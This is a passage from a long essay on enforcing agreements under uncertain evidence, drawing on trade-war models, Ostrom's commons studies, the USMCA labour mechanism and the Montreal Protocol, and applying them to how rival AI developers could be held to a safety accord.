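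Each country in his model chooses a public tariff and a concealed barrier. Each would gain from some protection of its own market, but the other would lose more. They agree to charge no tariffs and to keep concealed barriers low. At the end of each period, each country looks at how well it has done from trade, allowing for what it knows about its own economy. A bad result suggests that the other country has raised its concealed barriers, but does not prove it. Neither country knows what the other has seen.

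Under what Park calls private trigger strategies, a country that gets a bad enough result imposes a public tariff at whatever level suits it best, so the other country learns at once that punishment has begun. Both then charge tariffs for a time before returning to the agreement.

Only the accuser knows whether it had grounds for the accusation. The accuser gains in the first period, when it alone has a tariff, and loses during the tariff war that follows. If the war is too short, a country will accuse its partner whatever the evidence. If the war is too long, a country will keep quiet even when it has good grounds for suspicion, and its partner can cheat safely. The war therefore has to be just long enough to make the accuser indifferent between accusing and keeping quiet.

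In the two-developer example, an accuser that deviates first gains 2 and then loses 2 in each period of mutual deviation. At δ = 0.9, ignoring later alarms, it loses 1.8 in a one-period war and 3.42 in a two-period war. For the loss to equal the gain, the war must last one period, with about a one-in-eight chance of a second. Park's countries use such a lottery. The need to keep accusers honest therefore determines the length of the punishment, even if another length would deter violations better.

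Fast retaliation, which helped in the earlier examples, can do harm here. If the accused country can raise its own tariff immediately, the accuser gains nothing by moving first and loses from the trade war that follows. It will therefore never accuse the other, so neither country risks punishment for cheating. A very small country such as Antigua has the same problem even when retaliation is slow, since it gains almost nothing from raising its own tariff.

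Cooperation also requires evidence that becomes more sensitive to barriers as they grow, so that each increase adds more to the risk of punishment than the last. Otherwise a country that has begun to cheat may have no reason to stop before it reaches its preferred level of protection.

Even when these conditions hold, Park finds that the two countries should tolerate higher hidden barriers than the lowest they could sustain. To push barriers lower, they would have to act on weaker evidence and fight more unnecessary tariff wars, and each further reduction would bring a smaller benefit. In the earlier tariff formula, each country loses 1 per period when both sides have barriers of 10, but only 0.01 when both have barriers of 1. Cartels face a similar choice, and Green and Porter note that firms do best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter.

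Park sees a comparable tolerance in American policy on intellectual property. The United States puts countries with inadequate protection on a watch list, but reserves accelerated investigations and possible sanctions for those whose policies do the most damage.

### What a public verdict adds

Park then introduces a neutral third party, modelled loosely on the WTO. It has the same noisy evidence as the two countries. It cannot compel them and only announces when a country should begin a punishment. It gains nothing from anyone's tariffs, so it has no reason to invent a violation or overlook one. The countries can then choose the punishment that works best, because they no longer have to set the length of a tariff war to keep accusers honest.

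If complying countries are seldom punished, the best punishment is the mildest one available. The injured country imposes a tariff for one period, the accused country does not respond, and both return to the agreement. This is optimal when the chance of triggering a punishment after a period of compliance is below 25 percent at δ = 0.5, or about 13 percent at δ = 0.9. The two countries could not manage this by themselves, because each would gain from accusing the other without starting a trade war, and so would do it all the time.

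Suppose an auditor issues a separate verdict on each of the two developers. It wrongly faults a complying developer 5 percent of the time and catches a deviating one 80 percent of the time. If it faults only one, that developer must comply for one period while the other may deviate, and refusing ends the accord. If it faults both, both deviate for one period. The expected loss from deviating is about 2.03, again just enough to deter it. The accord is worth 29.6 to each developer, up from 27.1 under mutual punishment, even though false alarms are about as common as before. A one-sided penalty lowers the pair's combined earnings from 6 to 5 for a period, while mutual punishment lowers them to 2.

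When evidence is poor, the countries should instead threaten a permanent tariff war. This becomes the best punishment once the chance of punishment despite compliance passes a threshold somewhere between a third and a half (four-ninths in Park's worked example). The countries can strengthen deterrence by acting on weaker evidence or by punishing for longer. When the evidence is already unreliable, lowering the standard of proof further mostly adds punishments of countries that complied, so punishing for longer works better. But false alarms this frequent would usually end the agreement within two or three periods, so it would produce little cooperation.

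Park also compares the two systems numerically. The third party helps considerably when the evidence is fairly accurate and hardly at all when it is poor. With good evidence, it lets the countries punish more often but for less time, and concealed barriers end up lower. These simulations use one simple trade model and one assumed relation between barriers and evidence, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. They may also understate what a real panel could do, because Park deliberately gives his third party no benefit from combining the two countries' evidence.

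This line of research also gives a reason for the WTO's cap on retaliation. Lockwood and Zissimos found that a cap keeps countries from reaching free trade in a model where they can see each other's tariffs. Zeng (2018), in *Essays in International Trade Policy*, adds a cap to Park's model, where evidence is private and noisy, and finds that it can make both countries better off. Someone then has to check the retaliation too, since a country could keep its tariff within the cap and add concealed barriers. If panels are costly to set up, sufficiently patient countries do best to call one only when a dispute arises.

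### Hiding one's circumstances

Governments can also conceal how badly they want protection. *On the role of retaliation in trade agreements* (Martin and Vergote, 2008) models a setting in which only a government knows how much it values its import-competing industries at a given moment. As with escape clauses, a government must give something up when it sets a high tariff, or it would exaggerate its need for protection.

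The simplest cost would be a payment to the trading partner, but governments rarely make such payments. Adjusting export subsidies could also work in theory, although WTO rules prohibit them. That leaves tariffs, but if the partner raises its own tariff at the same time, that tariff no longer fits the partner's circumstances. Martin and Vergote show that patient governments can always do better by adding some delayed retaliation, in which a high tariff today makes worse treatment more likely later.

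This retaliation should be one-sided, so that one government gains what the other loses. Mutual punishment makes both worse off, even when neither has done anything wrong. On this account, a government must accept retaliation to have its claims believed, and retaliation occurs even when an agreement is working well.

As evidence, Martin and Vergote point to antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a government says foreign firms are selling too cheaply. Governments can aim these duties at particular countries, and their use grew greatly over two decades. Safeguards, which are harder to impose and must apply to all countries, remained uncommon over the same period. Governments were also less likely to bring a WTO case for an industry that could retaliate through an antidumping duty of its own. This fits the theory, but much the same pattern could arise if governments were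 using antidumping duties as a convenient legal tool for ordinary protectionism.

A government can also suffer for revealing that it wants little protection. WTO tariff commitments are usually ceilings, so members may charge less. Suppose the ceiling is 10 percent. One government is under heavy pressure from industry and wants to charge 12, while its partner is under little pressure and charges the 5 it prefers. If these pressures never change, the first government can infer that its partner would still charge 5 in a tariff war, so it loses nothing by breaking the agreement and charging 12.

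Bagwell (2009) calls this a ratchet effect in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information*. To avoid looking weak, the second government may charge the full 10 percent, although it would rather charge less. The problem eases if political pressures change over time, because a government that is weak now may be able to retaliate later. The more slowly these pressures change, the more patient governments have to be to keep the agreement going.

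### Safety effort as a concealed barrier

Outsiders can read a developer's published safety policy as easily as a tariff schedule, but the work behind it is harder to observe, like a hidden trade barrier. If a company releases a strong model surprisingly early, it may have cut its testing short, or it may have found a better way to train models. Outsiders' evidence is often ambiguous in this way at present, though how much they could verify is a large question of its own.

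Green and Porter assumed a stable industry in which firms know what normal demand looks like. AI developers have no settled idea of a normal rate of progress, so a trigger based on it would soon be out of date, and nobody would know its false-alarm rate. But penalties would be easier to target than in the cartel, where firms cannot punish a suspect without punishing everyone because they sell identical goods at a single market price. AI developers sell distinct products under their own names, so customers, suppliers and other signers could penalize one company.

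The penalty should probably be a payment rather than retaliation in kind. In the auditor example, retaliation after a mistaken verdict against one developer would allow its rival to neglect safety for a period, putting the public at risk. A payment avoids this, and companies are much more used to paying one another than governments are. It also wastes less when the verdict is wrong, although it would still have to be large enough to deter violations and small enough for an innocent company to survive.

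Park's reason for tolerating small violations may not apply to AI safety either. Small trade barriers do very little harm, as do some lapses in safety work, but skipping a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could do far more. For commitments like that, an accord might reasonably set a lower standard of evidence and accept more false alarms, provided the first consequence was mild, such as a prompt outside inspection.

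An auditor could serve as Park's third party only if its verdicts were public and reasonably accurate. If it reported only to the company it had examined, rivals would still have only their private suspicions. The evidence could stay confidential, because the third party in the model announces only its decision, and this might make it easier for developers to give an auditor access to their trade secrets. The auditor would also need to have no stake in the outcome, which is doubtful if the company it examines chooses and pays it. The signers could estimate its error rates by having it examine some systems with planted faults and others known to be sound.

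Even a good auditor would not remove the ratchet effect if the signers relied on reciprocity. Rivals may believe that a developer with a strong commitment to safety would keep testing carefully whatever they did, and so not be deterred by its threat to respond in kind. The developer might then do only the minimum that the accord required, to avoid looking easy to exploit. An independent body could avoid this problem by collecting fines from money deposited in advance, since the penalty would not depend on the careful developer's willingness to lower its own standards.

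## Penalties that grow with repetition, from irrigation groups to Mexican factories

Farmers who share an irrigation canal face much the same temptation as the two developers. They all want the water to last, but each gains by taking more than the agreed share. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed shared water, pasture or forest under their own rules for a century or more. Members watched one another closely and punished violations. The penalty for a first offence was usually very small, and only repeat offenders risked heavy penalties or the loss of their rights.

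### Cows, water and saké

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and could demand and keep cash or saké from anyone they caught there illegally. Spanish irrigators got much of their monitoring free, because where farmers took water in turn, the next in line waited for the farmer before him to finish and would object if he ran over.

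Fines in the Spanish systems were often low, and officials adjusted them to the offender's means. Ostrom estimated from Castellón's records for 1443 that farmers had about 25,000 opportunities to steal water, while the recorded thefts numbered about 200. Even if the guards missed several thefts for each one they caught, most farmers followed the rules.

Ostrom argues that people in such a group will comply as long as they believe most others do. Catching an offender reassures everyone else that the guards are doing their job, even if the fine is trivial. It also warns the offender that a second offence will be noticed too. A heavy fine on someone with an unusual problem, such as a crop about to die, may only cause resentment, and the group has to go on living with that person. Guards may also hesitate to impose a fine that would ruin a neighbour, but they will readily ask for a small penalty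 such as a bottle of saké.

A mild penalty also allows for the possibility that the rule is wrong. In one Japanese village, guards found a large group, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the commons before the official opening day. The group needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

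These communities had survived, so studying them cannot show how often graduated sanctions fail. Ostrom also looked at fisheries and irrigation schemes that had broken down, and these generally lacked such sanctions. But they lacked other things too, including clear boundaries and a say for users in making the rules. Her cases therefore suggest that graduated sanctions help, but they don't show how much.

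### Telling mistakes from bad faith

Two adverse verdicts are much stronger evidence of deviation than one. The auditor from the previous section wrongly faults 5 percent of complying developers and catches 80 percent of deviating ones. If one developer in twenty deviates persistently, the chance that a developer really is deviating is about 46 percent after one adverse verdict and about 93 percent after two in a row. The second figure assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent. If the auditor repeats a badly designed test, the second verdict adds little evidence.

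Reserving the heavy penalty for a second offence therefore reduces what complying developers pay for false verdicts. Deviating gains a developer 2 per period and raises the chance of an adverse verdict by 75 percentage points. A flat fine would have to be at least 2.67 to deter it, and a complying developer would pay an average of 0.13 per period because of false verdicts. If the fine is instead 0.5 after a clean period and 4 after a period with an adverse verdict, a developer that always deviates pays an average of 2.64 per period, which is more than it gains. One that always complies pays about 0.03.

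However, a first offence is now profitable, because a developer with a clean record gains 2 by deviating and expects an immediate fine of only 0.4. If it gets caught, it can behave for one period and start again, so it could deviate more than half the time. If a fault instead stays on the record for ten periods, the same strategy allows deviation in only about one period in twelve. A complying developer would then pay about 0.10 per period, still less than under the flat fine. A small first penalty can make violations rare, but it leaves the first one profitable, so it suits rules that a group can tolerate being broken occasionally.

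### Experiments with fines and forgiveness

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether groups could keep an agreement that no outsider enforced. The eight people in each group repeatedly divided their tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine a member, and some could do both. The results below are for the version that gave participants the most tokens, and so the greatest power to overuse the shared investment.

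| Arrangement | Share of the maximum return achieved | Share left after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21 percent | 21 percent |
| Fines only | 37 percent | 9 percent |
| One discussion | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| Repeated discussion | 73 percent | 73 percent |
| One discussion, after which the group chose to have fines | 93 percent | 90 percent |

In one experiment, people who could fine each other but had never agreed on a rule used fines freely, sometimes in revenge, and ended up worse off than groups with no fines at all. Groups that talked first and then chose to have fines hardly needed them. Ostrom stresses in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that discussion alone reduces overharvesting, although standard theory predicts no effect. The experiment did not compare rising fines with flat ones, but it suggests that the parties should agree on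 what counts as an offence before anyone starts to punish.

Real parties also misread one another. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber built such errors into a repeated prisoners' dilemma in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Their 384 participants played games with a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, a computer reversed one choice in eight, and players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. One of the four payoff sets was close to the two developers', with 3 each for cooperating and 5 for defecting alone.

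Where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, players facing these errors let a partner's first defection go unpunished about two-thirds of the time. Players in games without errors did so only 13 to 42 percent of the time. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, and many then gave the partner another chance. Fewer than one player in ten used tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in these treatments, and the successful ones were lenient.

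Leniency had limits. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, players cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. When cooperation brought only small gains, players overlooked just 17 percent of first defections, and those who always defected did best. Even in the more favourable treatments, 14 to 23 percent of players always defected, and a lenient partner gives them an extra round or two of easy gains. A 2016 replication succeeded, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of repeated studies.

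The participants chose when to punish but could not vary the penalty. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) tested graduated sanctions directly, in a laboratory game where groups shared a resource under either strict sanctions or sanctions that depended on a member's history of violations. Graduated sanctions did better in the long term. The results only partly supported another of Ostrom's ideas, that sanctions work better when the group has chosen them.

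The delay makes sense if mild first penalties tempt some people to break the rules until they have a record. An agreement that lasted only a year or two might end before the advantage appeared.

### A trade penalty for a single workplace

Ordinary trade retaliation often threatens people who had no part in the dispute, such as Florida's citrus growers in the steel case. The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020, targets the offender instead. It lets a government act against an individual workplace in another member country if that workplace denies its workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The workplace must be in manufacturing, services or mining and have some connection with trade between the two countries. Agriculture is exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's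 *USMCA* (2026).

Only a government can invoke the mechanism, but others can prompt it to act. In the United States, the Department of Labor and the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) jointly run a committee that receives complaints and has a hotline for confidential tips. Most complaints come from unions, though two dismissed workers started a case against a tyre maker in 2025. In three cases from the autumn of 2026, the committee took about a month to decide that the evidence was credible.

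The United States then asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish. If it finds a violation, the two governments draw up a plan for the workplace to correct it. If the governments cannot agree on whether workers have lost their rights, a panel of independent labour experts may take the case and inspect the site.

The penalties rise in steps. USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism* describes the main ones, and the agreement sets out how a workplace's record affects them:

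| Stage | What the complaining country may do |
|---|---|
| It asks for a review | Postpone the final calculation of duties on the workplace's goods |
| A violation is established and not put right | Withdraw the goods' tariff preference or impose a penalty |
| The owner has one earlier finding against it | Extend these measures to the same or related goods from its other workplaces |
| The owner has two or more earlier findings | Refuse the goods entry |

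After the first step, goods keep crossing the border, but the importer does not know what it will finally owe. If the case goes against the company, the U.S. Code lets the government apply duties and penalties to the shipments whose final bills it had put on hold. Stalling may therefore only increase what the company owes, whereas at the WTO it works to a party's advantage.

### Fifty cases and one mine

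By 13 October 2026 the United States had used the mechanism at least 50 times, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a trade association's tracker for customs specialists. About half the cases concerned the car industry, and most cases ended without a panel. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First comprehensive review of USMCA labor cases shows tool delivered wins* covers the 37 cases the United States had begun by June 2025. In nearly two-thirds of those that had concluded, workers fired for union activity got their jobs back.

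In an early case at the Tridonex car-parts plant in Matamoros, at least 154 dismissed workers won a total of more than $600,000 in back pay (USTR, 2024). In August 2026 the United States closed a case against a Yazaki plant in León after the company took steps that included declaring itself neutral between unions and adopting a policy on minority unions' rights (USTR, *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter*, 2026). The United States then resumed the normal settling of duties on the plant's goods.

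American officials said in July 2025 that the cases they had resolved had benefited nearly 45,000 workers and produced more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. That averages only about $130 per worker, so most of them must have gained in some other way, perhaps through a fair vote on their union. The 45,000 figure probably reflects the size of the workplaces more than how much changed in them.

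Panels had ruled in three cases by August 2026. Two found violations and one decided that it had no jurisdiction. The more serious violation was at Camino Rojo, a gold and silver mine in Zacatecas owned by the Canadian company Orla Mining. According to the panel's decision, published by USTR, the United States asked Mexico for a review on 29 August 2024 after a complaint from the miners' union Los Mineros. The panel inspected the site in December 2025 and completed its report in February 2026.

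The company had promoted a rival union over Los Mineros, and workers had lost their rights through threats and violence, according to E&E News' *Trump wins labor rights fight at Mexican mine*. The Department of Labor's *US gets 2nd win in front of US-Mexico-Canada Agreement panel* mentions claims of violence by known drug traffickers. USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds “Severe” Denial of Rights* (2026) reports that the panel called the denial of rights "severe". Yet the next step was another plan to remedy the violations. The plan aimed to secure reinstatement, compensation and access for the union, with tariffs to follow if the company offended again, according to the advocacy group Mexico Solidarity's *Mining Company in Zacatecas Used Drug Traffickers Against Workers, Mineros Union*.

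A mild first penalty makes sense for a manager who misunderstood a new labour law, but it is much harder to defend for threats and violence. The agreement allows penalties to depend on seriousness as well as repetition, but at Camino Rojo the company still received the leniency given to a first offence.

The mine's case also took almost 19 months from the request to the published decision. Simpler cases are quicker, and the typical time from complaint to resolution is about 75 days, according to the ICPA tracker. But the Akwel car-parts case in Ciudad Juárez lasted 22 months, even though Mexico found a violation within seven weeks, because the company needed time to carry out the plan. Three cases that the United States sent to panels in December 2024 still had no public outcome in the autumn of 2026.

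A repeat offender may also leave. The car-parts maker Manufacturas VU faced two cases at its plant in Piedras Negras. It closed the plant in 2023 without completing the second plan, and the workers the mechanism was meant to protect lost their jobs.

### A procedure that runs one way

Every case so far has concerned a workplace in Mexico. The United States can complain about any eligible Mexican workplace, but Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees union rights. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress called the conditions on complaints against American workplaces "important safeguards". Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico but not with the United States.

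Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026) recommends that the mechanism apply fully to all three countries and cover farm work, child labour and workplace safety. The unions credit the mechanism with dozens of victories but complain of flawed investigations and slow panels. In comments published by the American Economic Liberties Project, Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers likewise thought it had helped in some places but had not changed the general situation.

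One-sidedness also makes it harder to trust the accuser, which may gain from a groundless complaint, as in Park's model. When the United States opened a case against a Yokohama tyre plant in Coahuila in September 2026, it drew attention to the company's closure of a Virginia factory, with nearly 600 layoffs. The complaint came from a Mexican union and an international network of labour lawyers and may well be sound. But the United States is not a neutral judge when American jobs are at stake, and Mexico cannot easily file a complaint in return.

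The mechanism survived the first review of the USMCA, but its future is less certain. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to renew the agreement for another 16 years, though Canada and Mexico wanted to. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year unless the three countries renew it. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) also reports that the United States now taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent, so the agreement's most active enforcer shows little restraint in its own tariffs.

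American and Mexican negotiators formally added labour to their agenda in July, but the chief American negotiator expects talks on the harder questions to continue into 2027. The mechanism's text has not yet changed, and the United States opened three new cases under it between 25 September and 13 October. Congress originally set aside $180 million to help Mexico carry out its labour reforms and $30 million for monitoring. The Trump administration later ended some of the assistance projects, although it announced $23 million for labour law enforcement in Mexico in 2026. If Mexico's new labour courts and inspectors lack money, companies could find compliance harder, regardless of the penalties.

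### Late reports, skipped tests and secret training runs

Penalties that grow with repetition are workable in both irrigation groups and Mexican factories partly because violations recur, other people can usually find out about them, and each one does limited harm. The violator also stays around long enough to face the next penalty.

Late incident reports would meet these conditions in an AI accord. A developer would owe many reports over the years, and anyone who knew when an incident happened could tell if its report was late. The first late report might bring a public notice, the second a modest fine, and later ones an inspection at the developer's expense. Some state laws on AI already raise fines for repeated violations. If several developers missed the same deadline, the signers could ask whether it was realistic, as the Japanese villagers did about their opening day.

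Skipped tests are a less certain case because they vary in seriousness. Missing one routine test out of forty is close to taking a little too much water, but skipping the only test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is more like the violence at Camino Rojo, and should not be treated leniently even as a first offence. The accord could list in advance which omissions start on a higher step. For those, it could borrow the hold on customs duties and require the developer to pay the disputed fine into a separate account as soon as the auditor raises the matter. The developer would then gain nothing by delay, and would get its money back if it had done the test.

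The penalties would also have to escalate quickly. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and skips a test each time, and the accord reserves its serious penalty for the third offence. Even if the auditor detects each offence immediately, six months pass between the first and the third. For an impatient company, the earlier limit of about eight months then leaves only about two months for an investigation. It would make sense to keep a violation on the record for a certain number of releases, so that a company could not clear its name just by waiting.

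Developers would need to count violations by owner, as the USMCA does. Otherwise, a company could give each project to a new subsidiary with a clean record. Developers should probably not copy Törbel's practice of paying its official half of every fine. He could not easily invent an offence, because anyone in the village could count cows. An auditor paid the same way would be working from much more ambiguous evidence.

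Expulsion, the final penalty, is harder to carry over to an AI accord. A farmer expelled from an irrigation group loses water, and a Mexican factory shut out of the United States loses a huge market. An AI developer expelled from an accord loses only what the other signers can withhold, and it no longer has to follow the rules. If the accord offers its members little, a developer that finds compliance expensive may welcome expulsion.

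Ostrom's ideas may fit some problems inside AI companies better than they fit relations between rival developers. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies them to AI agents that make decisions within a business. The business can record the thousands of small actions such agents can take, and it can restrict an agent's permissions a little at a time. Rival developers cannot monitor or restrict one another in this way.

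Graduated sanctions do almost nothing to deter a developer that could achieve breakout with one decisive secret training run. Suppose the run gives the developer a permanent lead worth an extra 2 per period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that lead is worth 20 today, while the expected fine for a first offence in the earlier example is 0.4. The heavier fine for a second offence does not deter the developer, because it has no need to offend again.

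The preparations for such a run may be easier to penalise in steps. A developer might have to report large purchases of chips, declare new data centres and admit inspectors on request. These duties would recur, and chip suppliers or electricity companies might notice a breach. A single late declaration could be an honest mistake, so a prompt inspection would be a reasonable first response. But the steps should be few and close together, because a developer hiding a training run would use every warning to gain time.

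## The Montreal Protocol and trade restrictions on those who stay outside

Even if every member complies with an accord, outsiders can ruin it by taking over the work members have given up. Expulsion is also a weak threat if outsiders do well. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, dealt with both problems by restricting members' trade with countries that stayed outside.

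The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. A country that stopped making them would bear the full cost of switching to other chemicals but get only a share of the benefit, and a factory abroad might take over its customers. The Montreal Protocol at first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members later agreed to end nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 197 ratifying states and finds that none has used its right to withdraw.

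### A ban that members wanted to impose

From 1990, the treaty barred members from importing CFCs from non-members. From 1993, it also barred them from exporting CFCs to non-members and from importing non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. Members considered extending the import ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so a country did not lose trade merely for refusing to sign.

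The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat was credible, though threats to cut off trade often are not. Unlike a retaliatory tariff, which also hurts the country that imposes it, the ban on CFC trade with non-members protected members' manufacturers from foreign competitors that had not paid for switching away from CFCs, and it kept production from moving abroad. Once enough countries had joined, members were better off enforcing the ban than ignoring it.

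Barrett also argued that the ban created a tipping point. Suppose there are many identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs each of them 3, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. If countries with a share s of the world market have joined, a country that joins pays 3 and loses its trade with outsiders, which costs 10(1 − s). A country that stays out loses its trade with members, which costs 10s. Joining is at least as good when

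3 + 10(1 − s) ≤ 10s,

or s ≥ 0.65. Below 65 percent every country prefers to stay out, and above it every country prefers to join.

Early signers therefore risked being stuck in a small club, cut off from most of the world. The treaty avoided this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. (That figure is close to 65 percent only by accident, since the costs in the example are invented.)

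### Were cheap substitutes enough?

The rival explanation is that countries gave up CFCs because doing so had become cheap. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. A government that believed these figures would have had reason to join without the threat of trade restrictions. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988, before the treaty took effect, that it would stop making CFCs. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty required it, roughly as one would expect if each was acting for its own reasons.

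Cheap substitutes and trade restrictions could also have reinforced each other. If the cost of giving up CFCs falls from 3 to 1 in the example, the tipping point falls from 65 percent to 55. If the cost exceeds 10, a country will stay out even when all the others have joined.

Substitutes explain the behaviour of rich countries better than that of poorer ones, which had less money and more urgent problems. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with a larger budget if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but the money and the trade restrictions arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, is a better example of the trade threat working. It joined in 1992, and Duncan Brack, in his 1996 study of the treaty's trade measures, treats fear of the restrictions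 as an important reason.

Members hardly ever had to use the ban against a significant producer. Barrett's theory predicts this, since members need not carry out a threat that works, but one would also expect it if the threat had been unnecessary.

DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, but a developer that stopped training more capable models under an AI accord would have no cheap equivalent to offer. The accord would therefore need heavier penalties than the ozone treaty did, or members who were much more worried about the danger.

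### Helping Russia to comply

The ozone treaty has a separate procedure for members that break the rules. Another member, the treaty's secretariat or the offender itself can bring a case, which a committee of ten countries examines. The members can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the offender's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. This resembles the graduated sanctions of Ostrom's irrigators, except that the first step may be financial help.

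In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Its economy had shrunk drastically and its factories could not pay for the conversion. The members supported international aid on the condition that Russia report on its progress and export CFCs only to a few neighbouring countries. Russia objected strongly to the export limits, which put it partly in the position of a non-member. The other members had good reason to insist, because smugglers were bringing cheap CFCs into Western markets.

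Donor governments pledged $19 million in 1998 to help close the Russian plants, and production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late. The members never fully suspended Russia's rights. Doing so would have ended what influence they had over a large producer, which might have kept selling CFCs to any willing buyer.

Helping Russia was the right response because the country lacked money more than willingness, and because a few more years of production did limited damage. A small AI developer that cannot afford good security might also deserve help, but a rich one that hides a training run to get ahead of its rivals already has the means to comply.

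### The gas that should have been disappearing

Russia had admitted its breach, but a later one was discovered only because scientists were measuring the air. CFC-11 was once the usual gas for making insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Its concentration in the atmosphere had been falling steadily, as expected, but in May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent.

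The researchers concluded that new production, probably somewhere in eastern Asia, was the most likely explanation, though the evidence did not prove it. They had also considered that old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11 and that changes in air circulation can alter the measurements.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source using measurements from two islands downwind of China, one South Korean and one Japanese. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The stations covered too little of the world to locate the rest. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

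China inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes. No country imposed trade restrictions on China, whose government had its own reasons to act against companies breaking Chinese law. The government might have been less cooperative if it had been running the factories itself.

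Scientists could detect the violation without China's permission. CFC-11 has no significant natural source, lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a monitoring station can pick up emissions from a factory thousands of kilometres away. Even so, more than five years passed between the start of the increase in emissions and the first published report. A delay that long would be much more damaging to an AI accord than it was to the ozone layer, especially if the time available to respond shrinks.

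Violations of an AI accord would leave no trace in the atmosphere, so monitors would probably have to look for computing equipment instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. A satellite image of a large data centre does not show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, whereas unexpected CFC-11 in the air was itself evidence of wrongdoing.

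### Four proposals for AI

Several proposed agreements between governments would use market access or the supply of chips much as the ozone treaty used trade in CFCs. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out an early version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators properly oversee their AI developers and data centres. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and might also refuse to sell them chips. The proposal is modelled mainly on aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety regulators fall short of international standards.

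Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted a much stricter treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members would put all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

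Another proposal would start without either superpower. A coalition of middle powers would restrict AI-related trade with outsiders and publish a list of red lines in AI research, each with a matching penalty. Its rules would take effect once members had at least 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of world population.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, and mainly asks how such an agreement should end.

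| Proposal | Trigger | Penalty | Who applies it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country lacks certification | Loss of markets for its AI products, and possibly of chip supplies | Each certified country, under its own laws | AI software is hard to stop at a border |
| Scher and colleagues | A country stays outside or breaks the limits | Denial of chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, with sabotage or military attack as a last resort | Members, with the United States and China jointly deciding on formal measures | Either leader can veto a finding against itself |
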